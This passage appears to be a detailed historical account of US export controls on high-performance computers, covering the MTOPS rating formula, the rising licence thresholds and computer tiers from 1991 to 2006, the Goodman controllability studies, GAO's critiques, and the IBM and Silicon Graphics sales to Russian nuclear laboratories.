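| 64 of the simple processors, each with its own memory, joined by fast links | 200 + 31 × 0.75 × 200 + 32 × 0.60 × 200 | 8,690 |

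In the last machine, the discount gets steeper as the number of processors grows, to allow roughly for the time processors lose waiting for one another. C is 0.75 up to the 32nd processor, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 after that. Slow links lower the rating further. If the links in the 64-processor machine carried 10 megabytes a second instead of 20 or more, its rating would fall to 5,270.

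### What the rating left out

No real program keeps every arithmetic unit busy in every cycle. Programs often wait for numbers to arrive from memory, but the formula had no term for memory size or speed. Two computers with the same processors had the same rating even if one could fetch data twice as fast. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, Congress's audit office criticized MTOPS for this in December 2000, and also for ignoring how processors were connected.

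The formula included the speed of the links between processors only up to 20 megabytes a second. For the second to twelfth processors, it left out link speed if the processors were rated above 50 MTOPS. By 2001 the same control list restricted separate linking equipment only above 1.25 gigabytes a second, more than sixty times the formula's limit, so link speed can hardly have affected how one new machine was rated against another. The formula also left out the delay before a message arrives, which slows any program whose processors exchange many small messages.

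These omissions made machines built from many cheap processors look closer to a traditional supercomputer than they were. India's Param had the same problem when engineers tried to run the weather centre's forecasting program on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded in 2006 that CTP arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers such as the Crays, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers.

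The bureau also found that CTP overstated the scientific power of ordinary processors by up to a factor of two, because these processors now had extra units for sound and pictures, which handle several short numbers at once. If the 200-MTOPS processor had a unit that added eight 8-bit whole numbers in each cycle, R for that unit would be 8 × 200/3, or 533, and L would be 5/12. The unit would be rated at 222 MTOPS, higher than the floating-point unit, though it would be of little use for simulating an explosion. With both units working at once, the processor's rating would rise from 200 to 372 MTOPS.

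The largest omission was that manufacturers did not add together the ratings of computers joined by a local network or only by software. A hundred 200-MTOPS workstations on an office network were therefore still rated separately, although with suitable programs they could work on one problem. If a manufacturer had built the same hundred processors into one machine with dedicated fast links, its rating would have been nearly 12,000 MTOPS. The rules forbade exporters to use a general licence for equipment they knew would take a computer past the limit, but a buyer planning this had no reason to disclose it.

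### The thresholds of 1991 and 1994

In 1991 the United States and Japan agreed on a threshold of 195 MTOPS, which freed a few machines, including the Cray XMS, from supercomputer controls. Exporters seemed pleased at first. But when President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in February 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the threshold because the company's workstations now exceeded it. Commerce had published the safeguard rules only nine months earlier. They were meant for machines that cost millions of dollars, but they already covered deskside workstations.

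In September 1993 an interdepartmental report on promoting exports proposed a threshold of 2,000 MTOPS. Japan had to agree, and it objected that the United States was acting alone. The negotiators settled on 1,500 in December, and the new threshold took effect in February 1994.

The higher threshold lifted controls on computers that the United States had used for important military work. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, American engineers designed the F-22, the country's most advanced fighter, on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS.

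### The four computer tiers

The Clinton administration reviewed the controls again in 1995, using the Stanford study by Goodman and colleagues, and announced a new system that October. The Bureau of Export Administration put it into force in January 1996. The new rule dropped the word "supercomputer" and sorted all countries into four computer tiers.

| Computer tier | Examples | When an exporter needed an individual licence |
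| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Australia, Mexico | Never |
| 2 | South Korea, Singapore, Poland, South Africa, most of Latin America | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military users and weapons work, and above 7,000 for everyone else |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | For almost any computer |

The bureau said it based the 7,000 MTOPS limit on what the government could control. It expected computers up to that level to be widely available on world markets within two years, because manufacturers were putting several fast processors into one workstation and programmers were learning to divide hard problems among them. It based the 10,000 MTOPS limit on the significant number of strategic uses it had found at and above that level. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that neither law nor regulation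 defined "widely available" or "controllable".

The bureau said it would generally approve applications for the second tier and for civilian buyers in the third. For those buyers, the licence was mainly a way for the government to attach conditions. Only military and weapons-related buyers in the third tier faced case-by-case review, which considered the buyer's work and its government's ties to countries of concern.

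The limits for the fourth tier hardly changed. Sales to Syria and Sudan needed a licence if the computer ran at 6 MTOPS or more, roughly the speed of the Intel 386, a personal computer chip of the mid-1980s. The same figure was still in the regulations ten years later. The government could keep it however common such machines became elsewhere, because it wanted to refuse those countries nearly all computers.

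### From 7,000 to 190,000 in three years

By 1998 the Commerce Department saw a "decreasing probability" that the controls would achieve their purpose, according to its annual report on them, *High Performance Computers (Section 742.12)*, though it thought the very largest machines were still controllable. That year 31 of the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, supported freeing all computers below 4,000 MTOPS. The report names the United States and Britain as the only objectors in one passage, and the United States alone in another. Civilian buyers in China could already get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but the proposal would also have freed sales to military buyers.

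The threshold next rose on 1 July 1999. The White House said in a fact sheet that analysts expected manufacturers to sell tens of thousands of 2,000-MTOPS computers in the coming months, and that American companies planned to sell single chips above that speed by early 2000. The administration concluded that it could no longer control computers of 6,500 MTOPS or less. The fact sheet is on the same web page as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance for ECCN 3A981 with respect to controls on fingerprint analysis equipment*.

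The fact sheet also marked the end of attempts to identify a speed above which computers were dangerous. The national security agencies had determined that "no definitive line" separated computers that were useful for military work from those that were not. From then on, availability was the main reason for each new threshold.

More increases followed, several months apart. McLoughlin and Fergusson give both 30,000 and 33,000 MTOPS as the second-tier limit for February 2000. The higher figure is probably right, because the White House had expected a limit between 32,000 and 36,000. During 2000 the administration also stopped setting a separate limit for military buyers in the third tier. In January 2001, in his last days in office, President Clinton merged the second tier into the first and raised the third-tier limit to 85,000. He said he would rather end the controls on these computers,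 since no meaningful standard existed, but a 1997 law required him to keep them.

President Bush raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, effective March 2002. The reported reason was Intel's new Itanium chip, rated at 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them, rated at 190,000. The formula applies its discount to arithmetic units, not chips, so the server's rating would be between 188,000 and 193,000 if each chip contained three or four equal units. Treating each chip as a single unit would give only about 158,000. The government therefore seems to have set the limit to match this commercial server.

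The table shows changes in the threshold above which a buyer faced a licence requirement and possible safeguards. The figures for ordinary computers come from Goodman and colleagues for 1993, the White House for 1999, and McLoughlin and Fergusson for 2002 and 2004.

| Date | Threshold | Ordinary computers at about that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1984 | About ten named models, and new ones above 100 million floating-point operations a second | |
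| December 1988 | 160 million operations a second (proposal) | |
| January 1990 | 100, 150 and 300 million operations a second (proposal) | |
| June 1991 | 195 MTOPS | Some workstations exceed 195 by February 1993 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | |
| January 1996 | Tier 2: 10,000. Tier 3: 7,000, or 2,000 for military users | |
| July 1999 | Tier 2: 20,000. Tier 3: 12,300, or 6,500 for military users from February 2000 | Companies plan single chips above 2,000 within months |
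| February 2000 | Tier 2: 33,000. Tier 3: 20,000 for civilian users | |
| August 2000 | Tier 2: 45,000. Tier 3: 28,000 | |
| January 2001 | Tier 2 joins tier 1. Tier 3: 85,000 | |
| March 2002 | Tier 3: 190,000 | A single Itanium chip reaches 6,500, and a server with 32 of them 190,000 |
| April 2006 | Tier 3: 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure | In 2004 most new desktops are between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS |

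How long each limit lasted depends on what counts as an ordinary computer. A workstation passed the 195 MTOPS limit within two years. Single chips probably passed 1,500 in about 1999, since that July the White House raised a separate limit on chips from 1,200 to 1,900 to stop controlling those used in everyday personal computers. The 7,000 limit of 1996 lasted longer by this standard, but by 2004 many new desktops exceeded it, and the fastest exceeded 10,000, the level at which officials had once found significant strategic uses.

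Between July 1999 and March 2002, the limit for civilian buyers in the third tier rose 27-fold, while single chips became only about three times as fast, going from roughly 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS. The limit applied to the speed of the whole computer, so most of the rise reflected growth in the number of chips that manufacturers could put into a standard server.

### What each rise did to safeguards

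Under the 1996 rule, the government could impose a safeguard plan only as a condition of a licence, so each rise in the threshold removed the plan from every sale below the new threshold. In an example from the rule, an exporter could now send a 5,000-MTOPS graphics workstation to a civilian buyer in India under a general licence, which required no application. A few weeks earlier, that computer would have been at more than three times the threshold, and its buyer might have had to accept guards, logs and inspectors.

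The exporter still had to keep a record of the buyer, the price, the rating and the intended use, and after 1997 also had to notify Commerce of such a sale in advance. The buyer still could not pass the computer to a military or weapons-related user. The ban on access by citizens of the fourth-tier countries also still applied, but without a plan there was no right of inspection to enforce it.

The threshold was based on a computer's performance, but the safeguards dealt with its users. When the threshold rose past 5,000 MTOPS, it meant that the government no longer expected to keep track of computers at that level, not that their users had become more trustworthy or their programs harmless. A university with hundreds of users was free of supervision as soon as the threshold rose above its computer's rating, although misuse was hardest to detect at that kind of site.

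Supervised sales became very few. In fiscal year 1998 Commerce approved 75 licences for high-performance computers, worth $59.2 million, and refused six. In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security predicted that the latest change would reduce applications over the next six months by about 90 per cent, or six applications. That implies about seven applications in half a year before the change and perhaps one after it.

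### The case against raising the threshold

In September 1995, the Wisconsin Project argued against the change to 7,000 MTOPS in an article for the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun. It hoped Japan would refuse to agree. The State Department had written in a July memorandum that the United States should consider ending the arrangement with Japan if the two countries could not settle on an acceptable level.

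The article's main argument was about military use. A Pentagon survey had found that American weapon designers were using, or would need, computers of 1,000 to 10,000 MTOPS for missile-defence radars, infrared trackers, airborne lasers, stealth aircraft and rocket motors. The new limit would allow many of these machines to be sold to China if buyers only promised not to use them for military purposes, and an American official told the Project that civilian and military buyers in China and Russia did not really differ. Both countries were also about to sign a treaty banning nuclear tests, after which they would depend on computer models to maintain their weapons.

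The Project also rejected the claim that the controls were costing American companies sales. Commerce refused fewer than 2 per cent of high-technology applications, and Japan, the only other serious producer, had equally strict rules and competed only with the slowest American models. The Project suspected that President Clinton wanted to please Silicon Valley before the 1996 election. The Energy Department and the arms control agency also opposed the change, while Commerce and the Defense Secretary, William Perry, supported it.

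Later evidence partly supports the Project. Commerce's report on 1998 found that most computers designed in Europe and Asia were still below 5,000 MTOPS and that American companies dominated the market above that speed, so a limit of 7,000 went further than foreign competition required. The government also seems to have been too early in forecasting, in January 1996, that computers of 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available within two years. Three and a half years later, the White House still considered computers uncontrollable only up to 6,500 MTOPS.

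The Project had a weaker answer to the problem of enforcement. If the threshold had stayed at 1,500 MTOPS, by about 2000 it would have covered computers with a single mass-market chip, and the government could not have inspected every office in China that owned one. The Project showed that the computers freed from controls were useful for weapons work, and the government largely accepted this. But the Project did not explain how officials could have kept track of machines sold in such numbers.

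### A new measure in 2006

By 2004 the agencies had decided that MTOPS itself was part of the problem. It rated clusters of ordinary processors on the same scale as specially built vector supercomputers, which the government considered far more important for national security and could still control. Since 1999 experts had suggested alternatives, such as counting processors or including the speed of the memory or the links. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, all of these raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

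Adjusted peak performance, the formula that replaced MTOPS in 2006, is simpler. The manufacturer counts only floating-point operations on numbers of 64 bits or more, multiplies each processor's peak rate by 0.9 if it is a vector processor and by 0.3 if it is not, and adds up the results. The unit is the weighted teraflop, a trillion adjusted operations a second. The new threshold of 0.75 weighted teraflops allowed a peak of 2.5 trillion operations a second for a machine with no vector processors and about 0.83 trillion for one with only vector processors.

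The agencies chose the weights after comparing how the two types of machine performed on a range of programs, so the new measure reflected real performance somewhat better than MTOPS had. It was still a theoretical peak that did not account for memory, and it dropped the old formula's allowance for slow links. Computers on a local network still did not count as one machine. The bureau chose 0.75 partly because Chinese institutions had already built clusters from ordinary parts that ranked among the fastest computers in the world.

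The new limit freed all the computers that the old limit of 190,000 MTOPS had freed, plus some faster ones. The same rule deleted an exemption for computers below 500 MTOPS, which officials had repeatedly overlooked while raising the other limits. The exemption had been pointless for years because the national security controls no longer covered computers that slow.

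## Studies of whether computing power could still be controlled

When the government raised the thresholds in 1996, it argued that it could no longer control computers below a certain speed. It relied mainly on a study led by Seymour Goodman, a professor of information systems who worked on three such studies in the 1990s. In 1998 GAO, Congress's audit office, examined the evidence and found it weak. The Commerce Department replied that GAO had asked the wrong question.

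### Turning premises into numbers

In early 1995 an interagency group under the National Security Council asked for a study before that year's talks with Japan. Goodman and colleagues had about three months to do it. They started from the policy's three premises: that some important military problems need very fast computers, that hostile countries could use the results, and that the machines can be controlled. They then quantified the first and third.

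The third premise gave a lower bound for the threshold, the speed of the fastest computer that government and industry could no longer keep from a determined buyer. A threshold below this speed would require licences for machines that the buyer could get anyway. The first premise gave an upper bound, because too high a threshold would release the computers needed for important military uses. The authors therefore looked for such uses that needed somewhat more speed than the lower bound. If they found none, the controls would have no purpose.

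Both bounds could move. Uncontrollable computers became faster every year, while the speed needed for a given calculation stayed the same or fell as programmers improved their methods. Any particular weapon calculation would therefore eventually fall below the lower bound, and controls would make sense only as long as new and larger calculations took its place. The study called for the government to repeat the analysis at least once a year.

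They left the second premise mostly to policymakers and intelligence agencies. Their study includes a table of what selected countries could do, but they called it only a general indication.

### What made a computer uncontrollable

Goodman and colleagues treated controllability as a matter of degree. They called a computer controllable if officials and manufacturers could track it at a tolerable cost, and they accepted that people would disagree about what was tolerable. They looked at six features.

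| Feature | Easier to control | Harder to control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Needs liquid cooling and a special power supply | Fits in an ordinary office |
| Age | New, with its first owner | Several years old and ready for resale |
| Upgrades | The manufacturer's engineers install them | The owner inserts extra processors |
| Number in use | A dozen | Tens of thousands |
| Sales | Directly from the manufacturer | Through dealers and resellers |
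| Price of the smallest version | More than $1 million | Less than about $500,000, which many university departments could spend |

Upgrades were the biggest problem for a limit based on speed. In March 1994 Silicon Graphics sold its PowerChallenge with two processors for $128,000 and with 18 for $1.2 million. A customer could buy a small version below the threshold and add processors later. On most such machines the owner only had to switch off the power, insert the new boards and restart. Cray's CS6400 could stay on during the upgrade.

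Manufacturers had relied on their service engineers as "eyes and ears" at customers' sites. Owners who upgraded their own machines no longer needed the engineers, and the new machines could run for years with little or no help from the manufacturer. This also weakened safeguard plans, which had used the manufacturer's control of maintenance and spare parts as leverage over the owner.

Computers were even harder to track because they were resold and there were so many of them. One manufacturer said customers removed half of its high-end computers within four years, after which it might not know where they went. Companies' estimates of how many machines they could track ranged from about 200 to several thousand.

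In mid-1995 the fastest computers that the study classed as uncontrollable were the Cray CS6400 and the Silicon Graphics Challenge series. Silicon Graphics had installed several thousand Challenge cabinets. Both companies were confident that they knew where nearly all of their cabinets were, but could not know how many processors each now contained.

The study assumed that a computer became uncontrollable two years after its first shipment, once many were in use and a second-hand market had formed. It could therefore forecast the lower bound for 1997 from the products manufacturers were introducing in 1995. It put this bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, and more than 16,000 before the end of the decade. It acknowledged that one year might be more realistic for some models, which would have brought these dates forward.

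American computers set the lower bound for export controls. Russia, China and India had long combined many slow processors because they could not make fast ones, and their best machines had once been faster than any Western computer whose export could not be controlled. But Western manufacturers had begun to put several processors into ordinary workstations, and the speed of such machines had risen about a hundredfold in three years. Russian engineers built only four of their most powerful model, the MKP, before production ended for lack of paying customers. A foreign laboratory that wanted more computing power would now do better to obtain an American workstation than to build its own machine.

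### Military uses above the lower bound

To find the upper bound, the authors used Defense Department data on about 700 applications and interviewed some of the people who ran them. They asked what the smallest computer was that could do each job. Engineers were used to requesting larger computers, and the authors admitted that the answers were rather subjective.

The findings undermined the oldest reasons for the controls. A personal computer was enough to design a first-generation nuclear weapon. More advanced designs needed at least 1,500 MTOPS, but even the fastest computer would probably not be enough without data from nuclear tests. Codebreakers who tried every possible key could divide the work among many small computers, so the conclusion was that codebreaking could no longer justify a threshold.

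Lockheed designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on a mainframe rated at 189 MTOPS, but its senior scientists estimated that a machine of 0.8 MTOPS would have been just enough. A country that wanted its own stealth aircraft would have had more trouble with the advanced materials than with the computing power.

Most of the remaining uses had to produce an answer quickly or run on a computer small enough for a ship or an aircraft. Shipboard infrared sensors, acoustic sensor development and radar image processing needed around 7,000 to 8,000 MTOPS. Another group, including unmanned aircraft and detailed military weather forecasts, needed 10,000 to 15,000. A workstation of about 200 MTOPS could run a global weather model with a resolution of 120 kilometres, but the armed forces wanted 45 kilometres or finer.

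The authors considered two threshold ranges reasonable. A threshold of 4,200 to 5,000 MTOPS would cover everything controllable but would soon be out of date. One of 5,000 to 7,000 MTOPS would last longer and leave very few additional military uses uncontrolled. They advised against going above 7,000 in the near term.

The administration set the limits for the third tier at 7,000 for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military buyers. The military limit was at most half the speed that the study considered uncontrollable, and GAO later found that officials could neither explain nor document it. Goodman and colleagues had suggested that a low threshold could prompt officials to look more closely at individual sales, even if it could not keep computers of that speed out of a country.

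The study based its estimates of military need on American practice. It acknowledged that scientists with poor computers might have found methods that needed less computing power, in which case the controls would have protected even less than it suggested.

### Clusters of ordinary computers

Because the MTOPS formula rated each computer on an ordinary network separately, a buyer could stay below the threshold by building a cluster, a group of networked computers that work together on one problem. A cluster consisted of workstations, standard network equipment and software such as Parallel Virtual Machine, which was free on the internet. Many institutes already owned workstations that stood idle at night and at weekends.

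*High-Performance Computing*, a paper by American and Russian specialists (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), reported that IBM advertised that one of its clusters had replaced a Cray X-MP at the Livermore weapons laboratory. India had negotiated for a year over safeguards on a Cray from the same series.

A cluster's performance depended on the problem. In one test, researchers ran a weather model on up to 16 IBM workstations of about 40 MTOPS each, joined by an ordinary office network. The 16 workstations had a nominal combined speed of about 640 MTOPS, compared with 500 for a single-processor Cray, but took four times as long as the Cray to run the model. Using more than eight workstations brought little improvement. The researchers expected the cluster to reach only half the Cray's performance even with a network a hundred times faster.

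A weather model is hard to split efficiently across a cluster because each computer simulates one patch of air and needs the latest results from neighbouring patches before it can continue. Codebreaking can use nearly all of a cluster's power because each computer can test its own share of the keys and send a message only when it finds the right one.

Other problems fell in between. Researchers in another study used a model to predict that a cluster of 256 workstations would outperform a 16-processor Cray in running a program that traced chemicals in the air over Los Angeles, but only with a fast network, a parallel file system and efficient message software. As networks improved, more military problems could move to clusters. Goodman and colleagues already thought that clusters or networks of uncontrollable computers could at least adequately handle about two-thirds of the weapons research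 and development programmes they had examined.

They still did not let clusters determine the lower bound. A tightly connected computer could do anything that a cluster with the same total rating could do, but the cluster often could not do everything the connected computer could. Raising the threshold to match the largest clusters would have allowed exports of integrated machines that could run weather models the clusters handled badly. This reasoning seems sound, but it meant the threshold could protect only uses that were hard to divide among separate machines.

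The study also said that MTOPS ratings missed uses that depended mainly on communication between computers, such as military command systems. It warned the government not to "delude itself" that the controls were slowing these uses. By 2006 McLoughlin and Fergusson counted a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers as a high-performance computer.

### Remote use and control by application

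The 1995 study treats networks mainly as a way to combine computers. It barely covers remote users, although concern about foreign scientists using computers remotely had helped produce the 1984 controls. The study recommends a separate study of networked computing.

The 1994 paper, written by a group of Americans and Russians, dealt with remote use more directly. The group had presented its work at a joint meeting of the two countries' academies of sciences in December 1992. One member, Ivan Sofronov, headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The paper proposed that Western governments allow supercomputers into Russia in stages and relax the conditions as trust grew.

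The first variable was the computer's purpose. The authors suggested starting with work of little direct military value, such as drug design, astronomy and airline reservations. Weather forecasting and oil exploration could follow more slowly. Semiconductor design and materials science would need greater caution, and the authors saw little reason to include codebreaking, submarine tracking or stealth.

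The second was who ran the computer, and where. The group considered a government centre in the United States or another NATO country the safest arrangement, even if Russians used the computer remotely. In 1985 the Pentagon had regarded Soviet scientists on American supercomputers as the danger, but seven years later this group preferred such access to an exported machine, because remote users could hardly take the computer apart to copy it, or divert it during an international conflict. But the group admitted that monitoring remote users' programs and telling one application from another was difficult.

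International centres ranked next in risk. Another proposal was joint ventures in which a Western partner, such as Boeing or Chevron, would be accountable for any misuse. Centres under purely Russian management would need the most trust.

The third was the type of control. Goodman, Levin and colleagues distinguished "hard" controls, such as a locked room, which prevent misuse, from "soft" controls, such as a usage log, which detect it. The safeguard plans of the time required both. The researchers wanted to relax the hard controls first and keep the soft ones for longer. A Russian centre might at first get a machine with little memory or basic software, then receive improvements each year if it kept the rules. This would give it a continuing reason to cooperate, whereas a buyer who already had the full machine would have less to gain by cooperating.

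Monitors abroad might eventually receive the logs by satellite. But the authors conceded that logs could only give a general idea of how people used a computer, and could not identify the problem a program was solving. They also said that enforcing such an arrangement required a civilian authority that Russia lacked, and that economic hardship and organised crime made it hard to create one. In 1996 the United States instead let Russian civilian buyers have fairly powerful computers without a licence or a safeguard plan.

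The 1995 study revived control by application in another form. It proposed that the government list the military uses that mattered most and could not be done well on computers whose export could not be controlled. The government would remove a use once ordinary machines could handle it at reasonable cost. Officials would then decide which exports to examine by looking at memory, network speed, physical size and reliability as well as MTOPS. This would have fitted the controls more closely to their purpose, but the government would have had to keep detailed and partly secret lists up to date, and exporters liked rules they could apply themselves.

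The 1994 paper also recommended sharply reducing controls on any product that had sold 100,000 units, unless there were compelling reasons not to. A year later, the companies estimated how many machines they could track, and the lowest estimate was about 200. Although the first figure is a threshold for relaxing controls and the second is the point at which tracking becomes difficult, the gap between them suggests that calling a computer "uncontrollable" depended heavily on judgment.

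### The 1998 follow-up

Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) applied the same method again in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy at the Close* and concluded that hardware controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". Fast computers had plenty of military uses, but it had become difficult to find uses that were extremely important, that a country of concern would probably pursue effectively, and that controls on computers could severely delay.

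In a mailing-list notice, *HPC Report*, Young (1998) described the study as 221 pages long, with short summaries of about 200 projects. The government noted in its press release, now in the archive of the Bureau of Industry and Security, that mail-order firms and other dealers were selling new and used high-performance computers around the world.

Existing rules based the licensing decision on a computer's speed at the time of export. One proposal for recovering some control was to use the highest speed the computer could reach with upgrades. A two-processor machine with room for 18 would then count as an 18-processor machine. This would have closed the gap that let a buyer start below the threshold and add processors later, but many modest computers would have needed licences.

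According to Georgia Tech's page on the study, it provided much of the basis for the major changes to the controls in 1999. Those changes raised the thresholds.

### GAO's objections

GAO published two reports in September 1998, one on the 1996 decision and the other on foreign suppliers. It objected first that the 1995 study contained no empirical evidence or analysis for its claim that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The study said that controlling them would cost too much but did not estimate the cost. GAO also found the study's figure of 200 to several thousand machines too vague to show when tracking would fail.

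GAO was right about the missing cost estimate, but "no empirical evidence" seems too harsh. The study had data on prices, sales channels and numbers of machines, which are relevant evidence. It did not measure how many computers reached forbidden buyers, or what it would have taken to stop them.

GAO also objected that nobody had assessed what countries of concern could do with the computers. The government had asked for such an assessment, but the study dealt almost entirely with American uses. Its principal author told GAO that the government did not systematically collect the necessary data. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had information on how other countries could use such machines for nuclear weapons, but officials had not used it in the decision.

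The Energy Department completed a study of this in June 1998, two and a half years after the thresholds rose. According to GAO, it found that the value of a faster computer depended on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on good test data:

- China would gain the most, particularly under a ban on nuclear testing.
- India and Pakistan could now make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, because both had collected data from their nuclear tests in May 1998.
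- Russia would gain less because it already had extensive test experience, but computers could increase its confidence in its existing weapons.
- A new nuclear state would probably manage only simple designs, for which personal computers were adequate.

These findings support GAO's view that the government should have studied particular countries before choosing a threshold. But the range that mattered for India and Pakistan lay entirely below the 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS that Goodman and colleagues had considered uncontrollable in 1995, so a computer could be dangerous in a country's hands and still be too common to control.

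The Defense Department was to study the non-nuclear risks but had not finished by September 1998. It blamed the delay partly on the Commerce Department, which did not supply the information Defense had requested until after 1 July.

### Foreign supply and controllability

GAO also examined foreign availability, which the Export Administration Act described as a supply of foreign products comparable in quality, free of restrictions, and available in sufficient quantity to make American controls ineffective. GAO found no such supply above 2,000 MTOPS for countries in the third tier.

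American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market. Three Japanese companies competed with them worldwide. Two reported no sales to third-tier countries, and the other, Fujitsu, did not report its sales by country. One German company had made several sales to third-tier countries, and a British company had never sold outside the European Union. Japan, Germany and Britain had controls similar to the American ones. American exporters told GAO that they had lost no third-tier sales to foreign manufacturers.

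That last finding is weaker than it looks. GAO did its research from 1997 to 1998, when most American sales to civilian buyers in the third tier already needed no licence. American companies were therefore unlikely to lose such sales, and their experience could not show what would have happened under stricter controls. Silicon Graphics, which by then owned Cray, refused to meet GAO because of a criminal investigation.

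The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was a "Cold War concept" that made little sense in a global market. It preferred "worldwide" availability, which included American computers already abroad. It said that tens of thousands or even millions of machines were in use, and that most European governments did not enforce American limits on re-export. It added that many military tasks needed only ordinary computers, and that access to a fast computer would not by itself improve a country's arms industry.

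GAO asked for evidence and received almost none beyond the Stanford study. It noted that Commerce had told Congress in March 1998 that effective controls depended on "setting control levels above foreign availability". The Defense Department also still listed high-performance computing as a critical military technology. But GAO agreed that large numbers of machines made control harder, and confirmed that Germany and Britain did not enforce American re-export rules for unlicensed computers.

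GAO asked whether a buyer could get an equivalent computer from a foreign manufacturer, while Commerce asked whether the United States could keep an American computer from reaching that buyer. A popular American workstation might have had no unrestricted foreign equivalent and still have been impossible to track through dealers in forty countries. A Japanese supercomputer came from a foreign supplier, but its manufacturer sold so few that governments could follow each one. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency complicated the distinction by observing that the United States helped create foreign availability when it exported computers and parts.

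According to GAO, American companies exported 3,967 computers of at least 2,000 MTOPS from January 1996 to September 1997. Of these, 220 went to the third tier, or about ten a month. The government could have reviewed that many sales, since it had approved 395 licences for high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 alone. But 2,862 went to the first tier, where they needed no licence and could later be resold. The argument that the computers were uncontrollable therefore depended mostly on resale and upgrades, and neither side had good data on those.

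### Checking the forecasts of 1995

| Forecast by Goodman and colleagues | Later evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Computers of about 7,500 MTOPS would be uncontrollable by late 1996 or 1997 | In July 1999 the White House still considered computers uncontrollable only up to 6,500 MTOPS |
| The lower bound would exceed 16,000 MTOPS before the end of the decade | The limit for civilian buyers in the third tier rose to 20,000 in February 2000 |
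| Russian, Chinese and Indian computers would lag behind uncontrollable Western ones | In 1998 GAO reported about 2,500 MTOPS for China's, about 2,000 for India's and no more than 2,000 for Russia's |

The third forecast held up best, although China had announced a 13,000-MTOPS machine that American officials could not confirm. The second looks nearly right if the threshold is a fair guide, but the government set its thresholds partly by the study's own reasoning, so the comparison is not an independent test.

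The first forecast appears to have been at least two years early. The Commerce Department nevertheless said in a May 1998 press release that the study's predictions had "proved correct". According to the release, the study had predicted that computers of more than 2,000 MTOPS would become widely available by 1997. That was a much easier test, since according to the study itself, computers of twice that speed were already uncontrollable in 1995.

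Export figures also seem to count against the first forecast, although exporters reported a computer's speed at sale and the forecast concerned the speed its owner could reach by adding processors. Only 329 of the computers exported from January 1996 to September 1997 were rated above 7,000 MTOPS, which was towards the low end of the range that companies thought they could track. Some of the 3,638 slower machines could probably have passed 7,000 MTOPS after an upgrade. GAO asked the agencies whether any country of concern had illegally upgraded an American computer this way, and they had no evidence of it.

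## Audits and investigations of who used controlled computers

In 1996 and 1997 American computers reached two Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, a Chinese military institute and an Indian institute connected with missile research. Congress responded by ordering the Commerce Department to check every fast computer sold to third-tier countries. Companies had sold nearly all of the machines in these cases without a licence, and therefore without a safeguard plan. The cases are better seen as evidence of what happened when the government stopped reviewing most sales in advance, although critics of the administration treated them as proof that the controls had failed.

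### Russian weapons laboratories

IBM's Moscow subsidiary began negotiating with Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons laboratory, in early 1995. The Justice Department later described how the sale proceeded in a press release, which appears in USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998).

IBM at first followed the rules, applying to the Commerce Department in February 1996 for a licence to sell the laboratory one of its RS/6000 computers. It also needed a German licence because it planned to ship the machine from Germany, but the German government refused in May. At about that time the subsidiary began separate talks with Ofort, a Russian company affiliated with the laboratory's agent, about a network of RS/6000 computers joined by a fast switch. It arranged for laboratory staff to see such a network at a Japanese government facility. In September it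 sold Ofort 16 computers and two switches for about $1.5 million, knowing they were going to the laboratory. They reached Arzamas-16 by truck in early October. In mid-October Commerce told IBM that it would not grant the original application. The subsidiary then helped install the 16 computers and sold the laboratory one more for about $600,000.

Each of the 16 computers may have been below the speed threshold, since the MTOPS formula rated computers on a network separately. But that would not have made the sale legal, because an exporter needs a licence for a computer of any speed if it has reason to believe the buyer will use the machine to develop nuclear explosives.

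On 31 July 1998 the subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts. It received the maximum criminal fine of $8.5 million, or $500,000 a count, and a civil penalty of $171,000, together about four times the price of the computers. According to Miller (1998), a Washington Post reporter, the subsidiary had told IBM's headquarters that the machines were for oil field research. In October 1997 an IBM spokesman quoted by the Acronym Institute (1998) had said that IBM tried to recall the computers but that an "overseas reseller refused to cooperate". The plea showed that IBM's staff in Moscow had known the destination all along.

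Russia declined to return the machines. Under a later agreement between the two governments, 16 of them moved from the weapons laboratories to a civilian "open computing center" in Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*.

Silicon Graphics sold four Power Challenge servers to another weapons laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, in September 1996. Goodman and colleagues had used this product line as an example of computers that owners could expand after delivery. According to *Selling US Supercomputers*, testimony by the Wisconsin Project, an advocacy group, two of the servers had eight processors and two had four, and each could reach 4.4 billion operations a second with more processors. Johnston reports that GAO found the laboratory could get 9,000 MTOPS, and possibly 14,000, by joining the four servers together.

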